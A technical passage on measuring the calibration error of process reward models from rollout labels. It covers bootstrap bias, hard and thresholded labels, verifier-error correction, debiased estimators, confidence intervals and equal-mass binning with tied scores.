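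The correlation ρ depends on the number of rollouts. Prefixes of one question share the PRM's mistakes, but if each prefix has its own rollouts, the sampling noise is independent across prefixes. More rollouts reduce only this independent noise, so ρ goes up. If v = p, the PRM makes no mistakes and ρ is zero. An evaluator therefore has to estimate ρ from the data. Wang's correction is for a different problem, sequential samples that depend on each other over time.

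### Why a bootstrap leaves the bias in place

Many evaluators use a *bootstrap* to put error bars on an ECE. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, recompute the ECE, and repeat perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate would vary between datasets.

When prefixes from the same question are correlated, the evaluator should resample whole questions. Each replicate consists of 500 questions drawn with replacement, along with all their prefixes, scores and labels, which are included twice if a question is drawn twice. Drawing prefixes individually would treat them as independent and, with a design effect of 12.7, would make the error bars on an average too narrow by a factor of √12.7, or about 3.6.

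Even a correct bootstrap does not remove the bias, because it resamples the original dataset, where the gaps already contain chance errors with standard deviation τ. Resampling adds fresh errors of about the same size, so for a calibrated model the variance of the gaps doubles and the average ECE goes up by a factor of √2. For the perfect PRM with one rollout per state, the original estimate averages 0.045 and the replicates average 0.063. A 95 percent interval taken from the replicates would typically run from about 0.04 to 0.09, although the true value is 0. A standard bootstrap correction, which subtracts the increase from the original estimate, would still leave about 0.026.

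*A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals for the squared calibration error contained the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error was small. A simpler problem from the paper suggests why. When we estimate the square of an unknown mean by squaring the average of n observations, the estimation error is of the order of 1/n if the mean is zero, and of the order of 1/√n, which is much larger, if it isn't. Estimates for calibrated and miscalibrated models differ in a similar way, so Sun and colleagues build their interval from two separate limiting distributions and include zero when the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration.

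## Label errors that more rollouts do not remove

Adding more states reduces the finite-sample bias of binned ECE if each state's label has expected value p(s). Otherwise, more data brings the measured error closer to the wrong value.

Suppose that a labelling procedure gives a state with success probability p a label whose mean is g(p). With unlimited states, the calibration error measured against these labels is

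E | E[ g(p) | v ] − v |.

For a perfect PRM, where v = p, this is the average distance between g(p) and p. The table shows that distance for four kinds of faulty label when success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Label | Mean at p = 0.1 | Mean at p = 0.4 | Mean at p = 0.8 | Measured error of a perfect PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of rollouts that pass | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
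| 1 if any of 8 rollouts passes | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.389 |
| 1 if p exceeds one half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 1/T, where draw T is the first success | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.145 |
| Fraction that passes a verifier with 2% false passes and 10% false rejections | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.043 |

A miscalibrated PRM can also appear well calibrated, because any PRM with v = g(p) has a measured error of zero. A PRM trained on faulty labels tends to learn g(p), so a held-out test set with labels that have the same fault will not reveal the miscalibration.

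### Labels that reduce eight rollouts to one bit

A hard label is 1 if any of K rollouts succeeds, so its mean is 1 − (1 − p)^K, as *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) also derives. At p = 0.1, this mean rises from 0.57 with 8 rollouts to 0.81 with 16 and over 0.9999 with 100. More rollouts make the label worse because, in the limit, every state from which the policy has any chance of success gets a 1. The measured error of the perfect PRM in the table is 1/2 − 1/(K + 1), which rises from 0.389 with 8 rollouts to 0.490 with 100.

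The same paper shows that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable. A state with one success in eight rollouts gets a label of 1, and so does a state with four. If success probabilities are spread evenly, the chance that p is below 0.1 is 23 percent for the first state and less than 0.1 percent for the second.

Solving for p does not undo the distortion in bin averages, because the curve is not a straight line. Suppose half the states in a bin always succeed and half never do. The hard labels average 0.5, and solving 1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.5 gives p = 0.083, although the true average is 0.5. The evaluator needs the original counts. Saving them takes no extra compute, while the rollouts that produce them can take a lot. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) ran eight completions for each of nearly a million steps, which took about 23,040 GPU hours, and then trained a PRM on the hard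 labels.

Thresholding the success rate at one half also gives a binary label, which becomes a step function of p with enough rollouts. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, simulated this with inputs x spread evenly between −3 and 3, true probabilities p = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) and a label of 1 whenever x was at least 0. The predictor output p exactly, yet its average ECE over 500 repetitions at each sample size, with ten equal-width bins, stayed at about 0.1151 from 500 samples to 10,000, while the standard deviation fell from 0.0062 to 0.0013. The limit is the average distance between p and the step function, which is (ln 2)/6, or 0.1155, less a small correction because x stops at 3.

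Thresholding also reversed the ranking of predictors. Leznik included an overconfident predictor that used 6x in place of 2x. Its binned error was 0.077 against the true probabilities but 0.0385 against the thresholded labels, because its predictions were closer to 0 and 1. It had a lower ECE than the perfect predictor in all 1,000 repetitions of 1,000 samples each.

A single rollout is an unbiased label, so a perfect predictor's ECE against ordinary 0/1 outcomes goes to zero as the sample grows. Leznik acknowledges this convergence in the introduction, but also mistakenly argues that ECE has a permanent error against these outcomes.

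### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator could save compute by sampling from a state only until a rollout succeeds. If the first success comes at draw T, then 1/T looks like a natural label, with one success in T attempts. But the run always ends on a success, which makes the fraction too high. Its mean is

Σ p(1 − p)^(t−1) / t = −p ln p / (1 − p),

with the sum over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At p = 0.5 the mean is ln 2, or 0.69. Half of the time the first draw succeeds and the label is 1, and the lower labels from longer runs don't make up for it.

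Sampling until the second success removes this bias if the label is 1/(T − 1), where T is the draw on which the second success occurs. The second success comes at draw t with probability (t − 1)p²(1 − p)^(t−2). Multiplying by 1/(t − 1) and summing over t gives p² × 1/p = p. A state with no chance of success would never reach a second success, so the evaluator needs a cap on the number of draws. If sampling reaches the cap before the second success, the label should be the usual fraction, the number of successes (0 or 1) divided by the number of draws, which keeps the rule unbiased.

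*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead saves rollouts along a solution by labeling its steps in order and stopping at the first step where all eight rollouts fail. Stopping does not bias the labels of the steps already labeled, because each step has its own rollouts. Filling in zeros for the later steps would bias their labels, because eight rollouts all fail 10 percent of the time at p = 0.25, and the states after that step may be as promising as the ones before it.

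### Rollouts from another policy

Because p(s) depends on the policy, rollouts from a different policy estimate a different number. Suppose a solution needs ten more steps. A policy that gets each step right with probability 0.98 will finish correctly with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, while a weaker policy with probability 0.95 per step will finish correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If an evaluator tests a PRM for the stronger policy with rollouts from the weaker one, a score that is exactly correct for the stronger policy will look 0.22 too high, however many rollouts the evaluator uses.

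Such mismatches can easily enter a dataset. Xie and colleagues collected solutions from several Qwen models but ran all the rollouts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Their labels therefore estimate that model's chance of success, whichever model wrote the prefix. The labels suit a PRM that will guide Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but not one that will guide the other models.

The labels also depend on the sampling settings. Ding and colleagues generated many of their solutions at temperature 1.0, but ran the rollouts at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.8, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 80 percent of the probability. The same model used at temperature 1.0 without that restriction has different success probabilities. At temperature zero, almost every label is 0 or 1.

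No general formula converts one policy's success probabilities into another's. Two states with p = 0.5 for a weak policy may have p = 0.6 and p = 0.95 for a strong one, depending on why the weak policy fails in each. The evaluator has to run the rollouts with the policy and settings that the scores are meant for.

### Is the step correct, or will the policy succeed?

Research on PRM training data describes rollout labels as very noisy. Most of this research uses rollouts to judge whether a step is correct, which is a different target from the success probability.

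Ding and colleagues used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Four Llama and Qwen models each completed the solution eight times from every step. The researchers took the first step from which no completion succeeded as the predicted error. They called it underestimation if the predicted error came before the marked step, and overestimation if it came later or not at all. The predicted location was wrong for 56.2 percent of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

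The split between underestimation and overestimation is shown only in charts. Underestimation was most common on questions that the completing model rarely solved. Overestimation by the Qwen model was most common on questions it usually solved, while overestimation by Llama was spread more evenly.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgments of individual steps in another dataset, PRM800K. Across seven Qwen models, the labels matched the human judgments on 61.0 to 66.5 percent of steps. They then used a language model to look for rollouts that succeeded only by revising the step, and counted those as failures. With the larger of two judge models, agreement rose to between 66.9 and 71.0 percent, so self-correction explains only part of the disagreement.

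The success probability p(s) depends on which policy continues from a prefix, but the correctness of a step does not. If a prefix contains an arithmetic slip that the policy corrects seven times out of eight, the step is wrong but p(s) is 0.875. If a prefix begins an olympiad problem that the policy can rarely finish, every step may be correct while p(s) is only 0.1. In both cases the fraction of successful rollouts is a proper estimate of p(s), but a study of step correctness could count both as noise. *Beyond the First Error* reports that this noise is worse for models that check and revise their own work. These revisions do not distort estimates of p(s), because they raise the actual chance of success.

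Some of the reported noise comes from the hard labels. In a correct ten-step solution where p is 0.25 at every step, each step has a 10 percent chance that all eight rollouts fail, so there is a 65 percent chance that at least one correct step is labeled wrong. The studies don't separate these errors from disagreement about the target, so the 56.2 and 51.8 percent figures can't be used as error rates to correct a PRM's measured calibration.

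In one example from Xie and colleagues, a solution claims that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37) and reaches a wrong final answer. A PRM trained on hard labels scored the false claim at 0.889, which could be a sound estimate of p(s) if the policy usually corrects the mistake. But the same PRM scored the last step at 0.589, which is wrong for either target because the solution had already given its wrong answer and success was almost impossible.

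Cleaning up step labels can make them worse estimates of p(s). Near a suspected error, Ding and colleagues divide a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1. A step with a rate of 0.4, on a question the model solves half the time, gets a label of 0.8. This helps separate the quality of the step from the weakness of the model, and their PRMs became better at finding errors. But a PRM that learned these labels would overestimate the model's chance of success.

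### Correcting for verifier errors

The first section defined p(s) as the chance of passing the verifier, and rollouts estimate that without bias even if the verifier makes mistakes. Those mistakes matter when someone interprets the score as the chance that the final answer is *correct*. In the rest of this section, p stands for the chance that the answer is correct.

Let b be the share of correct answers that the verifier passes, and a the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

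mean label = bp + a(1 − p) = a + (b − a)p.

With a false pass rate of 2 percent and a false rejection rate of 10 percent, a is 0.02 and b is 0.90, so a true success rate of p = 0.8 appears as 0.724. At these error rates, labels are too low for states with p above 1/6 and too high for states with p below it.

Rerunning a verifier doesn't help if it always gives a given answer the same mark. Majority voting among different verifiers helps somewhat. With three verifiers that have these error rates and make independent mistakes, p = 0.8 appears as 0.778. Verifiers that compare answers with the same faulty reference solution will make the same mistakes, so voting helps much less.

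If a and b are known, the evaluator can undo the distortion by replacing each label with

corrected label = (label − a) / (b − a),

which turns 0.724 back into 0.8. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use this correction for human annotators, and the same algebra works for rollouts. The evaluator corrects every state's label before binning and then computes the ECE as usual. Eight passes out of eight become 1.11 and no passes become −0.02. These values should stay as they are, because clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 would bias the bin's average. Unlike hard labels, the corrected ones have the right average in every bin, because the distortion is a straight line.

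The correction adds variance. At p = 0.8, the label from one rollout has a variance of 0.16 with a perfect verifier and 0.26 after correction. With a poor verifier (a = 0.3 and b = 0.7), the corrected variance is 1.47. This added variance increases the finite-sample bias of binned ECE. Hanada and Futami simulated a perfect predictor with 8,000 examples, three annotators and error rates estimated from the same data. The corrected ECE was still off by 0.013 on average.

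Ignoring the label errors can do more damage, especially if someone uses the labels to recalibrate a model. In one of their experiments, on census income data with simulated annotators, the models' average ECE was 0.066 against the original labels. Recalibrating in fixed bins against the noisy labels raised it to 0.092, while recalibrating against corrected labels lowered it to 0.008. But on a medical-expenditure dataset, temperature scaling with corrected labels increased the ECE from 0.107 to 0.121. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) also uses an estimated model of the label errors to correct calibration, mainly for medical images, and finds that these errors affect calibration methods more than they affect network training.

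In practice a and b are estimates. Suppose people check 200 correct and 200 wrong answers by hand and find the rates above. The standard error of b is then 0.021 and that of a is 0.010. A bin whose corrected average is 0.8 inherits a standard error of

√( (0.8 × 0.021)² + (0.2 × 0.010)² ) / 0.88 ≈ 0.019.

More states or rollouts will not reduce this error. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 3,000 hand-checked answers of each kind. The error also shifts all the bins in the same direction, so it does not average out across them. Hanada and Futami's bound on the total error has separate terms for binning, sampling and this error, but the last term contains the unknown true rates, so it does not give a confidence interval. A practical alternative is to resample both the questions and the hand-checked answers in every bootstrap replicate, and to re-estimate a and b each time. The spread of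 the results will then include the uncertainty about the verifier.

Hanada and Futami can also estimate the rates without any hand-checked answers. With two annotators, they divide the examples into a low-score and a high-score group. The six unknowns are two error rates for each annotator and the true share of positives in each group. The data also provide six numbers, because each group shows how often each annotator gives a positive label and how often both do. With three annotators, the groups are not needed. But the method requires the annotators' mistakes to be independent given the true label, and two automatic checkers with the same reference answers would violate this requirement.

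### When the error rate depends on the score

The inversion assumes that a and b are the same at every score, which may well be false for math verifiers. If hard problems more often have answers in an awkward form, such as an interval or a matrix, the verifier will reject a larger share of correct answers on the problems where a good PRM gives low scores.

Suppose a perfect PRM scores half the states 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The verifier rejects 30 percent of the correct answers in the low group and 5 percent in the high group, and it passes 2 percent of the incorrect answers in each. A fifth of the correct answers come from the low group, so an overall check finds a false-rejection rate of 10 percent, as before.

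| Score and true p | Mean label | After correction with the overall rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 0.8 | 0.764 | 0.845 |

The correction makes the result slightly worse, raising the measured error from 0.040 to 0.045, and misleadingly makes the PRM appear overconfident on hard states and underconfident on easy ones.

A violation is not always this harmful. Hanada and Futami tried their method on CIFAR-10N, a set of human-labelled images whose label errors are known to depend on the image. When they recalibrated a model against the raw labels, its ECE on those labels fell from 0.028 to 0.0045, but its error against the reference labels rose. The corrected ECE correctly rose too. This is only one dataset with two broad classes, animals and vehicles, so it provides little assurance about math verifiers.

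The evaluator can find out by checking answers by hand within each range of scores. If the rates differ, the evaluator can correct each range with its own a and b. Checking takes more work where scores are low, because correct answers are rare there. At p = 0.2, the evaluator has to read about 1,000 rollouts to find 200 correct answers.

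## Debiased estimators of calibration error

Noise raises the squared gap in a bin of n states by σ²/n on average. If we can estimate σ², the variance of score minus label, from the same data, we can subtract the excess. The *debiased estimator* of the squared calibration error does this in every bin and averages the results:

debiased squared error = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) × (gap_b² − noise_b)

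Here n_b is the number of states in bin b, N is the total number of states, and noise_b is the estimate of σ²/n_b for that bin. Some bins will have negative estimates, and these have to be left negative because the average is unbiased only if low estimates can offset high ones.

For labels of 0 and 1 the noise term is simple. If n states share a score and their mean label is ȳ,

noise = ȳ(1 − ȳ) / (n − 1).

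The mean ȳ of n labels at a given score has variance c(1 − c)/n, where c is the true success rate at that score. The expected value of ȳ(1 − ȳ) is c(1 − c)(n − 1)/n, so ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that variance.

### From weather forecasts to classifiers

Kumar and colleagues credit the correction to meteorologists who check forecasts against outcomes. In 2012, Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker pointed out that the plug-in estimator is biased and subtracted an approximate correction. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues found machine-learning papers still using the plug-in estimator and worked out how much less data is needed with the correction.

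Their theorem is about a model that outputs only B different scores, so each score is its own bin. It assumes independent examples with 0/1 labels, and each score must occur with probability at least 1/(2B). The goal is to estimate the squared error E² to within half of its value, with high probability. Up to a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant, the number of examples needed is

B/E² for the plug-in estimator, and √B/E² for the debiased one.

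Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore multiplies the data needed by about 100 for the plug-in estimator but only by about 10 for the debiased one. The proof also requires more than a few examples in every bin, a condition the theorem omits. This condition matters only if E² is above roughly 1/√B, which for 100 bins means a typical gap above 0.3.

In the plug-in estimator, noise in every bin pushes the total upwards, so the combined contribution of B bins is proportional to B. After the subtraction, the error left in each bin is roughly as likely to lower the total as to raise it, so the errors partly cancel and their sum grows only like √B. For a perfect PRM with one rollout for each of 10,000 states and 100 equally filled bins, the plug-in estimate of squared calibration error averages 0.0017, which would suggest a typical gap of 0.04. The debiased estimate averages zero, with a standard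 deviation of about 0.0003.

The debiased estimator's advantage is largest when data are scarce, there are many bins, or the model is nearly calibrated. It fades as the dataset grows if the model stays fixed, because the errors of both estimators then shrink like 1/√N.

The bias can also change which model someone picks. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, Kumar and colleagues wanted a recalibrated classifier with a calibration error below 0.015 and as many distinct output values as possible, since more values allow finer predictions. Upper confidence bounds from the debiased estimator allowed 100 values, while the plug-in estimator allowed only 15 and led to a classifier with a 13 percent higher mean squared error.

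### Fifty states with eight rollouts each

The variance estimate ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1) is wrong for rollout labels. It works for 0/1 labels because their variance depends only on their mean. A success rate measured from eight rollouts varies much less than a single outcome with the same mean, and how much less depends on how widely the probability of success differs between states.

The remedy is to measure the variance directly. Let d be the score minus the label of one state. The bin's gap is the average of n such differences, so the noise in its square is

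noise = s²/n, where s² = Σ (d − gap)² / (n − 1)

is the ordinary sample variance of d among the bin's states. If the states are independent, s² is an unbiased estimate of σ² = t + w/K, whatever the shape of the noise. It picks up the between-state spread and the rollout noise together, without anyone having to separate them, and it remains correct if some states have more rollouts than others.

Suppose a bin holds 50 states with 8 rollouts each. The mean score is 0.66 and the mean label is 0.60, so the gap is 0.06 and its square is 0.0036. The sample variance of score minus label is 0.05.

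| Correction | Calculation | Subtracted | Corrected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label as one 0/1 outcome | 0.6 × 0.4 / 49 | 0.0049 | −0.0013 |
| All 400 rollouts as independent | 0.6 × 0.4 / 399 | 0.0006 | 0.0030 |
| Sample variance of score minus label | 0.05 / 50 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 |

The first correction subtracts almost five times too much. Anyone who puts rollout fractions into a formula written for 0/1 labels is likely to make this mistake, and it can make a miscalibrated PRM look perfectly calibrated. For the coarse PRM from the previous sections (500 states, ten bins, 8 rollouts and t = 0.05), the formula would subtract about 0.0044 per bin, but the actual noise is 0.0014. The PRM could then have a true gap of 0.05 in every bin and still get a negative estimate on average.

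The second correction treats eight rollouts from one state as if they came from eight different states, so it leaves out most of the between-state spread. However, it is close to the right correction for an evaluator who cares only about these 50 states and so needs to remove only the rollout noise. For one state with label y, an unbiased estimate of that noise is y(1 − y)/(K − 1), and the right correction is the average of these estimates across the states, divided by n. If the scores in the bin are nearly equal, the variance of 0.05 consists of about 0.027 from the rollouts and 0.023 from differences between states, so this correction would be 0.027/50, or 0.0005.

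There is another way to write the same estimator, and Sun and colleagues use it for their confidence intervals. Multiply the differences d of every pair of distinct states in the bin, and average the products:

average of dᵢ × dⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j = gap² − s²/n.

The noise in two different states is independent, so the product of their gaps averages to the square of the true gap. The estimator leaves out the product of each state's gap with itself, because only those products contain squared noise. Sun and colleagues write their formula for class labels, but the algebra does not require labels to be 0 or 1.

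If the evaluator has corrected the labels for verifier errors, the sample variance already includes the noise that the correction adds to individual labels, but not the uncertainty in the verifier's error rates.

### Several prefixes from one question

Pairs also make it easy to handle prefixes of the same question. Their differences are correlated, so the product of two of them does not average to the squared gap. We can leave those pairs out as well, and average only over pairs of states from different questions. If question q has m_q states in the bin and their differences add up to S_q, the estimate is

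( (Σ S_q)² − Σ S_q² ) / ( n² − Σ m_q² ).

This is unbiased if questions are independent and the average difference does not depend on how many prefixes a question contributes to the bin.

The change can be large. Suppose the 50 states in the example come from ten questions, with five prefixes each and a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the noise is 0.0022 instead of 0.0010. The corrected squared gap then falls from 0.0026 to 0.0014, which lowers the typical gap from 0.051 to 0.037. If all 50 states came from a single question, there would be no pairs of states from different questions, and we could not distinguish miscalibration from the effect of one unusual question.

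A question may also have prefixes in several bins, which makes the bins dependent. This doesn't bias the total, since expected values add regardless, but it makes the total more variable because errors in different bins cancel less.

### Negative estimates, square roots and hidden errors

A debiased estimate of squared calibration error is negative about half the time for a calibrated model. For the coarse PRM with a true error of zero, about 56 percent of datasets would give a negative value. A negative squared error looks absurd in a paper, so researchers may be tempted to replace it with zero and then take the square root to return to the scale of the scores.

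Replacing negative estimates with zero and taking the square root both bring bias back. For the coarse PRM, the replacement raises the average squared estimate from 0 to about 0.00025, and the square roots then average about 0.009, which is not zero but is still much better than the plug-in version's 0.037. When the true error is well above zero, truncation hardly matters, and the square root makes the estimate slightly too low. When combining results from several benchmarks or training runs, it is therefore better to average the squared estimates, including negative ones, before taking a single square root.

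The square root of a squared calibration error is the root mean square of the bin gaps, whereas ECE is the mean of their absolute values. If nine of ten equally filled bins have no gap and the tenth has a gap of 0.2, the ECE is 0.02 and the root mean square is 0.063. The root mean square is always at least as large as the ECE, so a debiased value can exceed a published plug-in ECE for the same model even when both are calculated correctly.

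The correction also does nothing about errors that cancel inside a bin. The binned error is never higher than the true error, and the correction removes only the noise around it, so on average the debiased estimate is a lower bound on the true squared error. It can even hide errors that the plug-in estimate partly reflects. In the earlier example of bins with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the hidden errors raised the plug-in ECE to 0.023. The debiased estimator subtracts their contribution, so it averages zero for a PRM that is wrong by 0.2 everywhere. However, extra bins no longer add upward bias, so an evaluator can use finer ones, though this increases variance.

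### Correcting the absolute error

No such exact correction exists for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps. With n independent 0/1 labels, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in the true success rate c. The target, |c − v|, has a corner at c = v, which no polynomial has, so no estimate computed from the labels is unbiased for every c.

Kumar and colleagues propose an approximation, which they call heuristic. In each bin they pretend that the observed mean label is the truth and draw new mean labels from a normal distribution around it, with variance ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n. The average absolute gap in these draws is larger than the observed gap, and they take the increase as an estimate of the bias:

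corrected gap = observed gap − (average simulated gap − observed gap).

The debiased estimator was tested on an ImageNet classifier with 15 and 100 bins. Samples of various sizes were drawn from 47,000 images, and each estimate was compared with the binned ECE on all 47,000. The debiased estimates were closer to that value than the plug-in estimates, especially with small samples or many bins.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, replace the random draws with numerical integration over the same normal distribution, using 10,000 points within five standard deviations. This is faster and gives the same answer each time, but the underlying approximation is the same. The integral has a closed form, the mean of the folded normal distribution given earlier, so an evaluator needs neither random draws nor numerical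 integration.

For rollout labels, the variance should again be s²/n. In the bin of 50 states, the standard deviation of the gap is √0.001, or 0.032. The average simulated gap is 0.0607, so the correction lowers the gap only from 0.060 to 0.059. Using the variance for 0/1 labels would lower it to 0.045.

This correction reduces the gap by only 0.001, whereas the squared version brought the same gap down to 0.051. The method evaluates the bias at the observed gap, where it is small, but the true gap may well be smaller and the bias there larger. For a calibrated model, the correction removes only about 41 percent of the bias. If the coarse PRM were calibrated, its expected ECE would fall from 0.030 to about 0.018, although the true value would be zero. The bootstrap correction described earlier has the same weakness for the same reason.

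### Confidence intervals for the squared error

An interval has to allow for the different ways in which the estimate varies for calibrated and miscalibrated models. Write the observed gap in a bin as Δ + ε, the true gap plus noise. Its square is

Δ² + 2Δε + ε².

The debiased estimator subtracts the average of ε² but cannot remove its fluctuations, and the middle term fluctuates too. If all B bins have the same gap and the same σ, the variance of the estimate is approximately

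4Δ²σ²/N + 2Bσ⁴/N².

The first part comes from 2Δε, so it disappears when Δ = 0, and the standard deviation then shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N. For the coarse PRM with 500 states, the standard deviation is 0.0006 under perfect calibration and 0.0025 with a gap of 0.1 in every bin. The two parts are equal at a gap of about 0.027, so with 500 states the scaling changes around gaps that many PRMs might plausibly have.

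Sun and colleagues build an interval that, away from zero, is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, adjusted to keep the lower end from going negative. The threshold for including zero comes from the estimator's limiting distribution under perfect calibration. Taking the square roots of both ends returns the interval to the scale of the scores.

The theorems assume independent examples and a calibration gap that changes smoothly with the score. Scores must cover the whole range, and as the dataset grows, every bin must receive a growing number of examples while its share of the total shrinks to zero. The bins must also narrow fast enough to make the error hidden by binning negligible. For a single score whose gap changes at a limited rate, the number of bins must grow faster than N^(1/4) but more slowly than N. If the number of bins grows too slowly, the interval still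 covers the binned error but may not cover the true error.

The interval needs one change for rollout labels. Its threshold for including zero assumes that a label at score v has variance v(1 − v), which is true only when the label is a single outcome. With 500 states, ten bins and a 95 percent interval, that threshold corresponds to a typical gap of 0.052. Eight rollouts reduce the noise, so the threshold should correspond to a gap of about 0.018 for PRMs whose scores reflect nearly all the differences between states, and about 0.032 for the coarse PRM. With the original threshold, an evaluator would too often conclude that a PRM may be perfectly calibrated. Replacing the assumed variance with each bin's s² gives a standard deviation of √(2 Σ s⁴)/N for the calibrated case, where the sum is over bins. The other part of the interval needs no change because it already estimates its variance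 from the data.

In simulations with only 100 examples, these 90 percent intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals from two general-purpose methods did too, but they were wider. The bootstrap has poor coverage of small errors because a resampled dataset contains copies, and pairing a state with its own copy brings back the squared noise that the debiased estimator leaves out. Within a bin of fixed size, the average of the resampled debiased estimates is exactly the original plug-in value.

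Sun and colleagues give an example where the choice of interval changes the conclusion. A model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data had an estimated calibration error of 0.045. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.030 to 0.113, which suggests miscalibration, while their interval ran from 0 to 0.083.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, they estimated an error of 0.052 for a DenseNet recalibrated by temperature scaling, with a 90 percent interval from 0.043 to 0.060. Guo and colleagues had reported an ECE of 0.012 for a network of the same type, about what noise alone would produce. The two numbers do not contradict each other, because they come from separately trained networks and the 0.052 is a root mean square over bins of width 0.02. But an ECE that noise alone could produce is weak evidence that temperature scaling leaves no miscalibration.

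The theorems assume independent samples, so they don't cover datasets with several prefixes per question. Choosing one prefix at random from each question would satisfy this assumption, but it discards most of the labels and gives every question the same weight, regardless of how long its solutions are.

### Confidence intervals for the absolute error

The corner in the absolute value also gets in the way of an interval for ordinary calibration error. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, deal with it as one application of a method for estimating how much a population would gain from the best medical treatment for each person. They replace |Δ| with a smooth function, which in this case works out as

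Δ × tanh(βΔ).

For a large β this is almost equal to |Δ| except very close to zero, where its graph is rounded. As the dataset grows, β grows too, and the difference vanishes.

The method uses no bins. One part of the data serves to fit a calibration curve, which gives the average label at each score. The other part then supplies the estimate, including a term that corrects for errors in the fitted curve. (The parts can swap roles so that no data go to waste.) In the limit, the estimate is the average of

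sign × (label − score),

where the sign is +1 at scores where the model underestimates and −1 where it overestimates. Plug-in ECE is biased because it picks the sign of each gap from the same noise that it then measures. Here the sign comes from other data, so the noise in the average can go either way.

Outcomes must be bounded but need not be binary, so rollout fractions qualify. The examples must again be independent. Some states can have no gap at all, but not too many can have tiny nonzero gaps. The hardest requirement is that the fitted curve's error must shrink faster than N^(−3/8) if the sizes of the nonzero gaps have a bounded density near zero. A curve known only to have limited slope can be estimated at a rate of N^(−1/3), which is too slow. If its slope also changes smoothly, the rate is N^(−2/5), which is just fast enough.

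Perfect calibration is a special case here too, because the theorem requires the limiting variance to be positive. For a perfectly calibrated model, the sign is zero at every score and the limiting variance is zero, so the interval has no guarantee. It probably deserves little trust for a nearly calibrated model either. Whitehouse and colleagues' coverage experiments are about treatment policies, so they do not show how well the interval works for calibration error.

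If a lower limit on the calibration error is enough, a cruder version avoids the problem. It splits the questions into two halves, uses the first to decide at which scores the PRM is too high or too low, and averages sign × (label − score) over the second, where the sign is +1 at scores judged too low and −1 at scores judged too high. The expected value never exceeds the true calibration error, because wrong signs can only make it smaller. Since the signs are fixed before the second half is used, the estimate is an ordinary average, and the usual one-sided confidence limit applies even under perfect calibration. With 250 independent states in the second half, a gap of 0.1 at every score and the coarse PRM's noise, correct signs would give a 95 percent lower limit of about 0.07. If the second half contains several prefixes per question, the standard error should be computed from the variation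 between questions.

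## Equal-mass bins and the number of bins

To compute a binned ECE, an evaluator has to choose the number of bins and their edges. *Equal-width* bins divide the interval from 0 to 1 into B pieces of length 1/B. *Equal-mass* bins, also called quantile or adaptive bins, each hold about N/B of the N states. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) defines them by sorting the scores and using the score with rank bN/B, rounded down, as the upper edge of bin b. With 1,000 states and ten bins, the upper edges are the scores ranked 100, 200 and so on.

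The two schemes agree when scores are spread evenly over the range, but PRM scores often cluster at the ends. Park and colleagues used an uncalibrated PRM to set sampling budgets for the 500 competition problems in MATH500, and the budgets averaged 1.04 attempts per problem. At their target of 99 percent, a problem gets a single attempt only if its score is at least 0.99, so at least 480 of the 500 problems must have scored that high. With ten equal-width bins, the top bin would hold nearly all the problems, while equal-mass bins would have most of their edges between 0.99 and 1.

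If scores are continuous, the evaluator can use all the states both to set the equal-mass edges and to measure the gaps, even though the edges depend on the test scores. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* proves that, in this case, the states inside a bin still behave like independent draws from that range of scores once the edges are known.

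### Tied scores

That proof assumes that no two states have the same score. Ties are common, because language models asked for a confidence tend to give the same few round numbers, and isotonic regression maps whole ranges of scores to one value. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compares the two schemes on stated confidences for the MMLU benchmark, with ten bins. Their ECEs differed by up to 0.037 on identical answers and confidences.

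Suppose that 400 of 1,000 states have a score of exactly 0.9, that each state has one rollout, and that 90 percent of the 400 succeed. A program that starts a new bin after every 100 states could split the 400 over four bins, and the result would depend on the order of the tied states. If the program sorts pairs of score and label in Python's default order, which breaks ties by label, the failures come first. The first of the four bins gets 40 failures and 60 successes, and the other three get only successes. The four gaps between score and success rate are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.15, although the true gap is zero.

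Shuffling the tied states removes this artefact, but four bins of 100 still have twice the noise floor of one bin of 400. Keeping tied states together is better, even though it makes the bins unequal in size. The definition above keeps them together if each bin includes its upper edge but not its lower one. When two edges fall on the same score, the bin between them is empty and we can drop it.

### Simulations with a known calibration error

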